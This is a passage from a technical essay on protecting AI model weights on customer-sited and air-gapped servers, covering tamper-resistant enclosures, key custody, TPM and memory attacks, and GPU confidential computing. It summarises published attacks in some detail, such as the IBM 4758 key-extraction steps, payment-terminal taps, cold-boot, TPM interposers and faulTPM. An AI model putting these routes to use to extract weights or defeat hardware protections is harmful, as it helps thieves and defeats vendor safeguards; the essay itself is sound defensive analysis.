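A certificate covers only what is inside the boundary the manufacturer defines. An appliance could use a Level 4 card to protect the key and still keep the readable weights in ordinary accelerators next to it. The vendor could truthfully advertise the card's certificate, even though it would not cover the accelerators.

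### The IBM 4758 and the keys it gave away

The IBM 4758, a card that banks used to protect the cryptographic keys for their cash machines, was the first device approved at Level 4. Its mesh has several dense layers of conductive material embedded in resin. The conductors are non-metallic, look like the resin and react to chemicals in much the same way, so an attacker has trouble finding them or dissolving either material without the other. A hard metal shell surrounds the mesh. The card monitors the mesh for breaks, short circuits and changes in conductivity, and temperature and radiation sensors protect its memory.

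Clayton and Bond, in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, got keys out of it without damaging the enclosure. They attacked the cash-machine software that IBM supplied for the card, using commands that the software was designed to accept. University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* lists what an attacker needs: about 20 minutes alone with the device, one employee's permission to combine parts of keys, a $995 circuit board and about two days. The attack has four steps:

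1. The insider runs a program that makes the card encrypt the number zero under 16,384 different secret keys. These belong to DES, an old and fairly weak encryption system. This step takes less than ten minutes.
2. Somewhere else, the circuit board encrypts zero under one trial key after another and compares each result with all 16,384 at once. With average luck, it finds a match in about 25 hours.
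3. Using the key it has found, the attacker tricks the card into creating a stronger "exporter" key whose value he knows.
4. The card exports its other keys, encrypted under the exporter key, and the attacker decrypts them.

The large number of targets in the first step makes the attack practical. DES has 2⁵⁶ possible keys, about 72 quadrillion, and the board would need decades to find a particular one. With 2¹⁴ targets, it needs on average only about 2⁵⁶ ÷ 2¹⁴ = 2⁴² tries, or about 4.4 trillion, to find any one of them.

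IBM's designers had allowed the card to export a key only if it was encrypted under another key, which they expected to stay secret. The attacker knew this exporter key, so the software followed its rules and exported everything, with no physical tampering for the mesh to detect. A sealed model appliance also has to accept outside commands from its administrators and users, and even the best enclosure cannot distinguish a harmful command from a legitimate one.

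### Certified payment terminals

The enclosures Drimer and colleagues tested failed more directly. The researchers studied the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, two of the most widely used card payment terminals in Britain. They bought two of each model online for under $20 apiece, then took one of each apart and attacked the other.

The Ingenico terminal had a switch that reacted when someone opened the shell, a sensor mesh filling a whole layer of the circuit board, and resin and more mesh around its processor. A live ring surrounded some of the contacts, presumably to stop an attacker from injecting conductive liquid. The Dione had a simpler opening sensor and no protection against drilling from behind, but resin encased its processor and keypad together. Both protected their stored cryptographic keys fairly well.

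Neither the Ingenico nor the Dione terminal properly protected the wire between the terminal and the customer's bank card. The card's details and the customer's PIN traveled over this wire unencrypted, and a criminal who intercepted them could make a working magnetic-strip copy of the card. The researchers reached the Ingenico's wire by pushing a bent paperclip through a hole that the designers had left in the circuit board, which was accessible from a rear compartment for optional extras. On the Dione, they drilled a 0.8-millimeter hole and inserted a needle. They repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for the BBC, with permission, and recorded a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the alarm.

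Both terminals had passed Visa's evaluation. To pass, it was enough to show that planting a PIN-stealing bug would cost more than $25,000 per terminal or take more than ten hours. With practice, attaching the paperclip or needle took minutes.

Drimer and colleagues blame the design process as much as the evaluators. An industry insider told them that the individual parts met or exceeded best practice, but that nobody had told the designers how each part fitted into the security of the whole. The manufacturer also chose and paid the laboratory that evaluated its device, which gave it an incentive to pick a lenient one. The Ingenico terminal had never gone through official certification under the Common Criteria, an international security standard whose national bodies oversee the process. The British banks' trade association nevertheless described it as "Common Criteria Evaluated", relying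 on a secret report by a laboratory that the association refused to name. The researchers proposed that the bodies that license the laboratories pay outsiders $10,000 to $100,000 for each flaw they found in a certified device.

A model vendor could easily repeat the terminal designers' mistake by locking the decryption key in a secure module and then sending the decrypted weights over an exposed connection inside the server. A buyer or regulator reading an appliance's certificate should ask where the decrypted weights go and whether the certificate covers the whole route.

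### Why a GPU rack is harder to enclose

A GPU rack has none of the advantages that make a key-storage card easy to enclose. The card is small and gives off perhaps twenty watts, which can escape through resin and metal. If it fails, the owner can discard it and load the keys into another.

Heat is the biggest difference. A typical GPU gives off about 700 watts and a rack of eight servers nearly 45 kilowatts, according to *Cognitive Infrastructure* (2026), and Petrie and Aarne put Nvidia's newer B200 at up to 1,200 watts per chip. The server that Google certifies for Gemini draws up to 11 kilowatts. A cubic meter of air absorbs about 1,200 joules for each degree Celsius it warms. If the air warms by 15 degrees, the fans have to move 11,000 ÷ (1,200 × 15) ≈ 0.6 cubic meters every second. That takes large vents, which an attacker could also put tools through.

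Water removes heat better than air. About a liter a second, warming by 10 degrees, carries away all the heat from the 45-kilowatt rack, so two pipes are enough. In direct-to-chip cooling, coolant flows through metal plates attached to the processors. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) calls this the industry standard for dense AI racks, but adds that air still cools the lower-power components. The rack therefore needs vents as well as pipes.

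Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to let the heat out. Air could pass through a metal-coated foam that has no straight path through it, while radio sensors check that the foam keeps its shape. Liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to the building's water at the wall, so no pipe would run from outside to the chips. The protective layer could also fit between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would then have to be extremely thin and conduct heat very well.

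Cables also need openings, and the size of the enclosure determines which ones. If the enclosure holds one chip, the connections between chips are outside it, and the vendor has to encrypt all the traffic on them. A rack-sized enclosure keeps those connections inside and needs openings only for power and the customer's network, but it has a much larger wall to protect, and a single break-in exposes every chip.

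A larger enclosure is also more likely to contain a failed part. Suppose each accelerator has a 3 percent chance of failing in a year. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22 percent, in a sealed server with eight accelerators, and about 89 percent in a sealed rack with 72. Opening the enclosure for repairs undermines its security, since whoever can open it for maintenance can open it for other purposes. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators and leaving the failed ones in place. At this failure rate, about six of the 72 would fail in three years, so a vendor might include ten spares, which few customers would want to pay for.

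### False alarms

An alarm that erases the key also stops the service. A heat wave, a failing fan, an earthquake or a bump from a forklift may set it off. If the battery runs down while a server is in storage, the key is lost even though no one tampered with it. A connected server might get a new key within minutes, but an air-gapped one may have to wait for a technician with the right clearance. If 100 customers each have one rack with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in a year, on average one of them loses service each year because of a false alarm.

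Vendors can reduce false alarms by making the sensors less sensitive, but the sensors might then miss a careful attacker. *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning*, a study of battlefield electronics, describes a more flexible approach. Its prototype learned to recognize two kinds of normal surroundings and four kinds of physical attack, and could respond in stages and recover. A model appliance could pause after a mild disturbance and erase the key only when several sensors indicated tampering. The delay would give an attacker extra time, though probably not much if the server first cleared the readable weights from its memory.

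Erasing an appliance loses nothing irreplaceable, because the vendor still has the original weights. Erasure is therefore a much better response to tampering than destroying the hardware, unless the vendor also wants to stop the customer from using the chips.

### Designs for larger enclosures

Götte and Scheuermann avoid the cost of a fine mesh by spinning a coarse one. In their "inertial HSM", the computer stands still inside a rotating cage made of ordinary circuit boards. An attacker cannot solder a bypass onto the cage while it is moving, and if he slows it down, an accelerometer on the cage detects the change and triggers the alarm. He would need a purpose-built robot to work while rotating with the cage, because at 1,000 revolutions a minute, a person half a meter from the axis would experience more than 500 times the force of gravity.

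The pair built a prototype from off-the-shelf parts and used it to test power transfer, communication and the braking sensor. They judged that even a coarse mesh and an automotive accelerometer provide a useful level of security. The weakest point is near the axis, where the cage moves slowly and needs extra protection. The cage could suit a computer that runs hot, because air can flow through the gaps between the struts while the struts sweep across them. The design looks more practical for a single server than for a two-meter rack, which would need a formidable machine around it. In *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry*, Götte and Scheuermann (2026) returned to stationary meshes. Their newer technique sends an electrical pulse along the trace and examines the echoes, which change if someone alters the trace.

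*Anti-Tamper Radio* proposes filling the case with radio waves instead of covering its walls with mesh. A transmitter and a receiver inside measure the pattern of the signal's reflections, and the system sounds an alarm if the pattern changes too much. In principle this protects a whole computer without a solid wall of sensors. But Petrie and Aarne point out that the tests had used only metal probes, which disturb radio waves more than plastic ones. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) adds that a determined attacker could build a replica of the case and practice until he knew what the radio would detect. It proposes a panel that can electronically change how it reflects the signal, which makes the pattern harder to predict.

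The most detailed work on enclosures for AI chips comes from arms control. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would let countries or companies prove they are keeping to an agreement about AI development. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting one or more AI chips in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors them. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret keys of the chips and the processor, and could also permanently disable the chips. Petrie and Aarne consider three ways to disable a chip: a burst of high voltage from capacitors, thousands or millions of microscopic fuses built into the chip, and a reactive material called nanothermite that burns a hole in it. They found no public case of anyone breaking the current top-rated enclosures, but they think states can probably do it, at a cost that is hard to estimate.

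FlexHEG is a design, and only parts of it are being built or tested. A speaker at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) presented tests of GPU self-destruction using commercially available products. A tamper sensor could trigger the self-destruction. The startup TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a hiring post, jonathan h wrote that its product stops attackers from stealing model weights and prevents nanometer-scale modifications, but a hiring post is weak evidence that an enclosure works. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's work among the possible ways to verify AI agreements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rates the feasibility of such mechanisms, concludes that tracking chips with hardware that strongly resists tampering still requires research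 and development.

Even a very good enclosure is easier to defeat if the attacker has several to practice on. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) identifies this as a basic problem of physical protection. A ministry with ten sealed racks can set off the alarm in one, study what happened and try a different method on the next. The vendor's best response is to treat every alarm as a possible attack and inspect the rack before replacing it. Honest customers would then wait longer for a replacement after an accident, such as a forklift hitting a rack.

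### Seals at an air-gapped site

The vendor can learn of a break-in on a connected server almost immediately. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that the vendor can investigate any device that stops sending it. An air-gapped rack can only record the event in its own memory for a technician to find. If technicians visit every six months and a break-in is equally likely on any day, the vendor finds out three months later on average.

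A dishonest institution also has time between visits to repair the damage. It can order replacement stickers, practice applying them and have them in place before the technician arrives. Seals with random patterns make this much harder, but only if the technician brings the original photograph and compares it with the seal.

The post *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs* considers a site that the defender controls. There, the enclosure only has to slow an intruder down until guards arrive, and technicians can open it for repairs. A vendor can't rely on the guards at a customer's site, because they work for the customer. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a similar problem, in which governments might secretly tamper with chips inside a known data center, and proposes active oversight by outsiders.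 A vendor could ask for the right to make surprise inspections or keep its own guard in the room, but a defense ministry is unlikely to agree to either.

Replacing the whole server is probably easier to negotiate. Cirrascale already offers this to customers who cannot connect even to download a new model. If the old machine goes back to the vendor, a laboratory can take its time examining the seals and casing. By then, any stolen weights will be months old, but the vendor can still use the findings to decide whether that customer gets the next model.

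## Encrypted storage and the custody of keys

Once the vendor has encrypted the weights, it mainly has to protect the key. The hard part is delivering the key to a machine in the customer's building, and letting the machine use it again after every power cut, without giving the customer a chance to read it.

### From the vendor to a running server

Suppose the vendor is preparing a rack for the defense ministry. It picks a random 256-bit number, called the data key, and encrypts the weight file with it. The vendor's staff can still read the original file, but nobody can read the encrypted copy without the key. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 10⁷⁷, which is too many to find the right one by guessing.

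The vendor then encrypts the data key under another key, a step called wrapping. This lets the vendor change who can open the file by re-encrypting 32 bytes instead of a terabyte. The outer key can also belong to a particular machine. AWS's *Putting the pieces together* describes how AWS does this for storage in its cloud. Its key service decrypts the data key and re-encrypts it with a public key that identifies one physical server. Only that server holds the matching private key, so no other server can decrypt the data key.

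A vendor that builds its own racks can record each server's public key in the factory. If the customer bought the server, the vendor has to check that the public key comes from a chip inside it. Otherwise one of the customer's engineers could send a key he had generated on his laptop, and the vendor would wrap the data key with it, so he could unwrap it himself. Certificates from the chip's manufacturer can prevent this. The encrypted file can then travel by network or courier, and neither the courier nor the staff who unpack the rack can read it.

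At the site, the server should unlock the file only if it is running the vendor's software. The usual way to check is measured boot. A small program fixed in the hardware starts first. It computes a hash of the next program, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit, and sends it to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Then it starts that program, which does the same for the one after it. The TPM combines each new measurement with the value it already holds:

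new value = hash(old value, measurement)

Software can change the value stored in the TPM only by adding another measurement, and the value returns to zero only when the TPM resets. The final value therefore depends on every program in the chain and the order in which they ran. An attacker who has started an altered program cannot restore the expected value by adding more measurements.

When the vendor installs the rack, it has the TPM seal the key that unwraps the data key. Sealing means that the TPM encrypts the key and will decrypt it only when its measured value matches the one that the approved software produces. Once the TPM releases the key, the startup software unwraps the data key and decrypts the weights into main memory. In some systems, a hardware security module (HSM) elsewhere in the building does the unwrapping instead. If the TPM or HSM is sound, nobody at the ministry can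 read the weights before they are decrypted. After that, the operating system can read them, and on an ordinary server so can anyone with administrator rights.

AWS uses extra hardware to keep storage keys away from administrators. In Nitro, its cloud server design, a separate card starts before the main processors and unlocks the later stages of its own software with keys locked in a TPM, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. If the boot measurements have changed, those stages stay encrypted and the server goes out of service. Another chip holds the main processors in reset until the card has checked their firmware. The drive keys exist in readable form only in the cards' own memory, which neither AWS's operators nor any program on the main processors can reach.

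That protects the keys very well, but the card still has to decrypt whatever data the main processors read, or the drives would be useless. An administrator could therefore open the weights file and save a decrypted copy without needing the key.

Disk encryption makes the data on a stolen drive unreadable without the key. It also protects a whole server stolen while switched off, unless the server unlocks its own disk at startup. Even if it does, the thief has only the vendor's software to work with, not a readable drive. On a running machine, however, encryption is meant to be invisible to programs, so any program with permission to read the model file receives it decrypted.

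### Who holds the key

The outer key can be in four places, and each gives the customer something different to overcome.

| Holder of the key | What a restart needs | What stands between the customer and the key | What the vendor can do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor, online | A connection to the vendor | The vendor's approval of each release, then whatever protects the running server | Refuse the next release |
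| An HSM on site | A working HSM that the server can reach | The HSM's enclosure, and its rules about which machines and people it obeys | Nothing without a visit, unless the key expires |
| A chip in the server | Nothing from outside | The chip, its wiring and the startup software | Nothing without a visit, unless the key expires |
| The customer | The customer's staff or a device they keep | Nothing | Nothing |

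A vendor that keeps the key online is in the strongest position, especially if it releases the key only after the server has proved what software it is running. However, a network failure can then interrupt the service. Google's connected platform offers a compromise, though there the key belongs to the customer. If the link to Google is down, a machine that restarts cannot rejoin its cluster unless the customer has set a reboot window in advance. During that window, machines can restart even if the customer has disabled or deleted the key, according to Google Cloud's *Security best practices*. If a model vendor allowed a one-day window, a rack could restart during a day's outage, but a customer whose license had ended could also keep using the model for one more day.

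The air-gapped version of Google's platform keeps its storage keys in an HSM on site. Google Cloud's *Encryption at rest* describes two layers of encryption for block storage. The drives encrypt their own contents, and software encrypts each volume again under a separate key. The keys for both layers are in the HSM, so a stolen drive can't be read without it. But the HSM has to keep answering its servers' requests, and a customer who administers one of those servers can send a request that looks like any other. The attackers of the IBM 4758 similarly used commands that the card was designed to accept.

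### What customer-managed keys protect

The "customer-managed keys" that cloud companies often advertise protect the customer's data from the vendor, though a buyer could easily assume that they secure everything on the machine, including the model. In Google's air-gapped system, the customer's platform administrators can monitor and audit the keys, and can delete them to make the data unreadable when the customer leaves. Google Cloud describes the encryption as primarily for "customer content", which it defines as data that customers generate or provide, a definition that excludes Gemini's weights.

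Customers who want even more separation from AWS can keep their keys outside its data centers. AWS expects only a small percentage to do so, because for most the extra work and the risk of outages would outweigh the perceived gain in security.

None of this helps a model vendor, because whoever controls the key decides who can read the file. If the ministry controlled the key to the weights, it could authorize its own machine to decrypt them. It could also delete the key, but that would harm only its own service. The ministry must therefore control only the keys to its own documents, and the vendor must control the keys to the weights. The two sets of encrypted files can share drives.

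### Keys left in memory

Researchers have taken storage keys from many machines whose drives were properly encrypted. Most were laptops and desktop computers, where the attacker is someone who steals the machine from its owner. At the ministry, the attacker may be the customer, who has an owner's access to the machine.

One way to get the key is to read it from memory just after the power goes off. A memory chip stores each bit as an electrical charge, which takes time to leak away. Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008), in *Lest We Remember*, tested six computers at normal operating temperature and found that the memory took between about 2.5 and 35 seconds to lose its contents. When they cooled the chips to about −50 °C with canned air, typically fewer than 1 percent of the bits had decayed after ten minutes. This "cold boot" attack needed no special equipment, only brief access to a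 machine that was running or asleep. It defeated several disk encryption products, including BitLocker, which is built into Windows.

The key could be recovered even if a few bits were damaged. Encryption programs usually keep an expanded form of the key in memory to save time. For a 128-bit AES key, the expanded form has 1,408 bits, all calculated from the original 128, so most of the information is repeated several times. Halderman and colleagues could reconstruct nearly any such key within seconds when 10 percent of the bits were wrong.

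They also found that a TPM sometimes made encrypted drives less secure. A computer that requires a password at startup has no key in its memory while it is off. If a TPM unlocks the drive automatically, a thief can switch the machine on and the key will load into memory. An appliance that restarts without anyone entering a password has the same weakness.

Newer memory loses its data somewhat faster once power is cut. 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) reports that most DDR4 and DDR5 modules held no useful data after ten seconds at room temperature, though the firm advises waiting two minutes because one module took that long. The firm could not get usable results for the error-correcting memory common in servers, because the firmware overwrites it at startup. That overwriting is a countermeasure, but it fails if the attacker moves the modules to a computer that doesn't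 do it. Having the processor encrypt everything it writes to memory is a better countermeasure, because a stolen module then holds nothing readable. Many server processors can already do this, and the vendor only has to insist that the feature is on.

### Attacks on the TPM

In 2024 a hardware researcher known as stacksmashing read a BitLocker key from the wiring between a laptop's TPM and its processor. Tom's Hardware reported the attack in *BitLocker encryption broken in 43 seconds with sub-$10 Raspberry Pi Pico*. The laptop was ten years old and had an unused connector that made the wires easy to reach, so newer machines usually take more work. As designed, the TPM confirmed that approved software was starting and then sent the key, unencrypted, over exposed wires. The designers of the payment terminals made the same mistake.

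Encrypting the traffic stops an attacker who only listens, and the Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Security* describes how Linux encrypts it when sealing and unsealing keys. But an attacker who inserts a device into the wiring can also change messages, drop them or send new ones. *Protecting TPM Commands from Active Interposers*, a 2022 talk at the firmware conference OSFC, put the cost of the equipment for such an attack on a modern server at less than $30.

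The industry has no finished solution to this. The *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, which writes the TPM standard, proposes giving the processor a secret identity that depends on the firmware it started with. The processor would use this identity to set up a protected channel to the TPM, and altered firmware would produce the wrong identity. The document was a draft for public comment in May 2026 and carried a warning not to design products from it. It does not cover cold boot attacks or attacks that open the chips. It also assumes that a trustworthy remote verifier can check that the processor and TPM belong together, but an air-gapped rack cannot reach a verifier outside the building.

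Many computers have a TPM that runs as a program in a protected part of the main processor, so it has no exposed wires. In 2023 researchers at TU Berlin broke AMD's version with an attack they called faulTPM. They disturbed the processor's supply voltage at the right moment and extracted a secret unique to that chip, from which they could derive the keys to everything the TPM had sealed. Measured boot no longer protected the sealed keys, because the researchers could decrypt them without using the TPM. The equipment cost under $200, and with practice the researchers could break a new machine in two or three hours.

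The chip's secret never changes, so an attacker needs to extract it only once. Once the researchers had it, they could repeat the attack on the same machine in about 15 minutes. A customer who buys the server could therefore extract the secret before the vendor's technician arrives and use it once the weights are on the machine.

AMD cannot fix the affected processors, the Zen 2 and Zen 3 generations, with an update. Afonin (2026), in *A Decade of BitLocker Vulnerabilities*, knows of no public attack of this kind on later generations but warns that this does not prove them safe. He works for Elcomsoft, which sells decryption tools to investigators, so he has reason to follow the subject closely. Intel has built circuits into its processors to detect such interference. Google Cloud says the connected version of Gemini relies on Intel's attestation, so faulTPM itself is not the danger there.

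The easiest attacks target the startup software rather than the hardware. Ars Technica's *Zero-day exploit completely defeats default Windows 11 BitLocker protections* (2026) reports one called YellowKey that lets anyone with physical access open an encrypted drive within seconds. Another starts the computer with an old Microsoft program that has a known flaw but still carries a valid signature, so the TPM releases the key. This takes a USB stick and a few minutes, according to heise's *Attack bypasses BitLocker using Windows Recovery Environment*. Heise expected the problem to end when the old signing certificate expired in October 2026. But Afonin said the fix depends on each machine's firmware rejecting the old certificate, and he did not expect that to stop YellowKey, which exploits Windows' recovery software.

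These are flaws in Windows, but the vendor of any appliance has to decide what counts as approved software. If the vendor seals the key to one exact version, it has to reseal the key with every update. If it accepts any version that carries its signature, an old version with a known flaw will also unlock the weights unless the vendor makes the machine reject it. On an air-gapped rack, someone has to bring in each update and install it, and a customer who wants the weights has a reason to delay.

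Laptop owners can block nearly all of these attacks by setting a PIN that someone must type at startup before the TPM releases the key. Afonin calls a TPM with a PIN "practically a wall" on Intel machines, though on the AMD processors that faulTPM affects, an attacker can guess a short PIN quickly. This defense does not suit a sealed appliance, because the customer's own staff would type the PIN. It would stop a burglar or an employee who did not know it, but not the institution. If the vendor kept the PIN to itself, the rack could not restart without a technician.

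### Restarting without a connection

An air-gapped rack that restarts by itself must contain, or have beside it, everything needed to decrypt the weights, whatever encryption scheme it uses. Anyone who copies all of this, including the secrets inside the chips, can also decrypt the weights. The vendor therefore always depends on at least one part that the customer cannot read or copy.

The vendor can split the key between two such parts. It picks a random number A of the same length as the key K and calculates B = K ⊕ A, where ⊕ means comparing the two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Either A or B alone is a random number that reveals nothing about K, but A ⊕ B gives K back. If A is in the server's TPM and B is in an HSM in another room, an attacker has to defeat both devices. This is a real obstacle to a technician whose badge opens only one of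 the rooms, but the ministry can open both, so the split only gives it a second device to defeat.

To keep the institution out, the vendor could have its own technician bring B for each restart. If the rack restarted four times a year and the technician took two days to arrive, the ministry would be without the model for eight days a year, or about 2 percent of the time. A hospital might accept that, but a military headquarters probably would not. A compromise would be a key that lets the rack restart unaided until a set date, when a technician would renew it, although this would give the customer a reason to tamper with the clock.

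### The Nitro Security Key

AWS Outposts are racks and servers of AWS hardware that the company installs in customers' buildings. Every machine in an Outposts rack contains a small removable device called the Nitro Security Key. The machine encrypts all stored data and wraps the key material with a key held in this device. The key for the drive that holds the machine's own firmware also depends on the TPM and on secure startup. Nobody can read the data without the Nitro Security Key, and AWS treats destroying the device as equivalent to destroying the data. A customer returning a rack can therefore make all its drives unreadable quickly by crushing these devices, without having to trust AWS to wipe the drives.

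AWS warns customers to control access to the room with measures such as keys and biometrics. It says they could otherwise lose access to the encryption key, and with it their own data. The rack also has a lockable door.

If a vendor stored weights this way, the device would give them little protection while the rack was in service, because it would be plugged into a running machine in the customer's building. It would be more useful after the contract ended. A customer who had copied the encrypted drives would still need the device to decrypt them, and also the TPM, which leaves with the rack, if the weights depended on it too. But this works only if the customer gives up the device and has not already found a way to read it. The vendor should therefore collect the device, or at least watch the customer destroy it. AWS lets the customer destroy the device alone, which makes sense when the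 data is the customer's.

Google uses a similar device for its portable air-gapped appliance. According to Google Cloud's *Boot disk encryption*, the company ships three or more YubiKeys, small USB security keys, separately from the machine. Each unlocks the startup disk of one server blade. The blade needs its YubiKey only while it starts, but Google tells customers to leave the key in place until they move or return the system, and then to transport it separately in case someone steals the server. Transporting the keys separately protects well against theft in transit, but it cannot protect anything from the customer, who receives both packages.

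### Failed and returned drives

According to AWS's *Nitro System security in context*, AWS securely decommissions any drive in its data centers that has held customer data before the drive leaves its control, using methods from NIST 800-88, a US government guideline. A model vendor cannot do this at a customer's site, because the customer already has the drive when it fails. Under Dell's Keep Your Hard Drive service, the customer keeps the failed drive permanently.

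Erasing a failed drive is often impossible because the drive may no longer respond to commands, even though a laboratory could still read its chips. Overwriting a working solid-state drive is also unreliable, because the drive retires worn areas with their old contents still in them. Destroying the key avoids both problems by making every leftover copy unreadable at once, as long as the vendor encrypted the weights before they reached the drive.

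But the rack may still be using that key. If ten drives share one key and one of them fails, the vendor cannot destroy the key without stopping the other nine. The customer then has a failed drive with an encrypted copy of some of the weights, which becomes readable if anyone extracts the key from the rack in the next few years. If each drive has its own key, the vendor can destroy the failed drive's key without affecting the others. Google's air-gapped storage already has a separate key for each volume, which is close to one per drive.

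A determined customer institution gains little from a failed drive, because it can copy the encrypted contents of the working drives at any time. Careful disposal mostly stops dishonest employees and dealers who buy discarded hardware. To protect the weights from the customer, it matters more that the vendor changes keys when it replaces a model. The vendor should encrypt the new weights under a new data key and destroy every copy of the old key, including those in the HSM, in backups and in anything the TPM has sealed. But if the customer has kept a copy of the sealed key along with the encrypted weights, someone who later breaks that TPM can still read the old weights.

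## Protecting the weights while the model runs

Disk encryption stops protecting the weights once the server starts the model, because the processor calculates with the decrypted numbers. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. But the security firm Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judge it too immature for AI inference at the scale and speed required in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere in the machine.

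Confidential computing tries to keep the readable copy of the weights inside a few chips. How well it succeeds depends on the hardware generation.

### Confidential virtual machines

A program called the hypervisor runs each virtual machine on the physical server. Normally the hypervisor can read everything in the virtual machine's memory, and whoever administers the server controls the hypervisor. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) are processor features that remove this ability.

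Both encrypt memory in much the same way, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The processor gives each confidential virtual machine its own temporary key. An encryption engine next to the memory controller encrypts data as it is written to the memory modules and decrypts it as it is read back. Programs inside the virtual machine work as usual, but the hypervisor, or a technician who pulls out a module, gets only ciphertext.

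Encryption alone wouldn't stop a malicious hypervisor from replacing a page of memory with an older copy, or swapping two pages, to make the program inside malfunction. To prevent this, Intel puts a small signed software module between the hypervisor and the virtual machine, and AMD's processors keep a table of which virtual machine owns each page. Neither company tries to prevent the administrator from switching the machine off or refusing to start it, which wouldn't expose the weights.

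### Into the GPU

These protections end at the main processor, but the model runs on the GPU. The connection between the two, called PCIe, runs across the circuit board, where someone can tap it. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, was the first commercial line of GPUs to extend the protected area across that connection. Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, pieced together how it works on an H100, partly by intercepting the traffic of Nvidia's software, because much of the design is secret. For the weights, the route is roughly this:

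1. When the GPU starts, Nvidia's driver inside the virtual machine and a controller on the GPU agree on a secret. From it they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic.
2. Software in the virtual machine decrypts the weights, then encrypts them again under one of these keys. It puts the result in a staging buffer, a piece of ordinary memory that the GPU can reach and the administrator can read.
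3. The GPU fetches the encrypted data over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.

The weights then stay unencrypted in that region for as long as the service runs, protected by isolation. A firewall in the GPU blocks the server from reading the region, and the memory is in the same sealed package as the GPU, so there are no wires on the circuit board to tap. Gu and colleagues' account is a better guide here than *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but they leave that memory out of their list of encrypted paths, and they did not test the security.

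To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues read all 16 megabytes of the GPU's control registers, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode off, 7.94 percent of the fields returned a value. With it on, only 0.02 percent did, or 1,042 fields, and Nvidia has not published what those fields do. The researchers also found that Nvidia encrypts the contents of commands to the GPU's controller but leaves most of the accompanying metadata readable, so an administrator could follow the state of those commands and perhaps repeat, reorder or drop some of them. None of this exposed any weights. Because CUDA, the software through which programs normally use the GPU, is closed-source, the researchers could not determine whether it leaks anything.

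Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a tighter arrangement in which only the GPU can obtain the key to the weights, and the main processor passes along data it can't read. The weights would then be readable in one fewer place. Nvidia's design depends on both chips, so a flaw in either can expose the model.

### Between the GPUs

A large model is spread over several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over a fast connection called NVLink. Hopper can protect a single GPU, or a whole eight-GPU server in a mode called Protected PCIe. Nvidia says this mode removes NVLink encryption to improve performance. The mode also requires all eight GPUs and their four switches to belong to one virtual machine, according to Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*.

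A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose the NVLink traffic. It adds that NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may have trouble finding equipment that can decode the traffic. That might deter a hospital technician, but a state could have the equipment built.

The traffic normally consists of intermediate results rather than weights, so tapping it is not the same as copying the model. It can still give information about the weights. Suppose a layer simply multiplies its input x, a list of n numbers, by a table of weights W:

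y = W x

Each pair of x and y gives one equation for each row of W, and each row has n unknown weights, so an attacker with n independent pairs can solve for all of W. If n is 10,000 and each token gives one pair, about 7,500 words of text would be enough. The real calculation is much harder to reverse, because the data crossing NVLink is usually the combined output of several layers with other operations between them, rounded to a few bits. But an attacker who owns the server can record as many examples as they want.

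Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, has dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to another thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Its successor, Rubin, extends this to larger machines. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia promises nearly the same performance as without encryption across the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. That would suit a sealed rack well, since a model too big for one server could stay within a single protected area.

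The PCIe connection is also set to change. Under a standard called TDISP, hardware would encrypt it and the GPU would exchange data directly with the virtual machine, without the staging buffer. In June 2026, Tinfoil (2026), a confidential computing company, was still waiting for software such as the Linux kernel to support TDISP.

On the hardware now in use, the weights pass through these places:

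| Place | Encrypted? | What keeps the customer out |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Yes | The vendor's data key |
| The virtual machine's main memory | Yes | A temporary key inside the processor |
| Inside the main processor | No | Isolation within the chip |
| Staging buffer and PCIe | Yes | Keys shared by the virtual machine and the GPU |
| GPU memory | No | The firewall and the sealed package |
| NVLink (normally intermediate results) | Not on eight-GPU Hopper servers; yes on Blackwell | On Hopper, only the difficulty of tapping it |

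### Attestation and key release

This encryption is useless if the vendor's data key goes to the wrong machine. The ministry could start its own virtual machine without these protections and request the key. The vendor therefore needs proof of what is running before the key is released, and attestation provides that proof.

Two programs handle the decision. A verifier checks the proof, and a key manager holds the key and releases it if the verifier is satisfied. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the sequence for a closed model on a customer's site, and Gu and colleagues add the details for the GPU:

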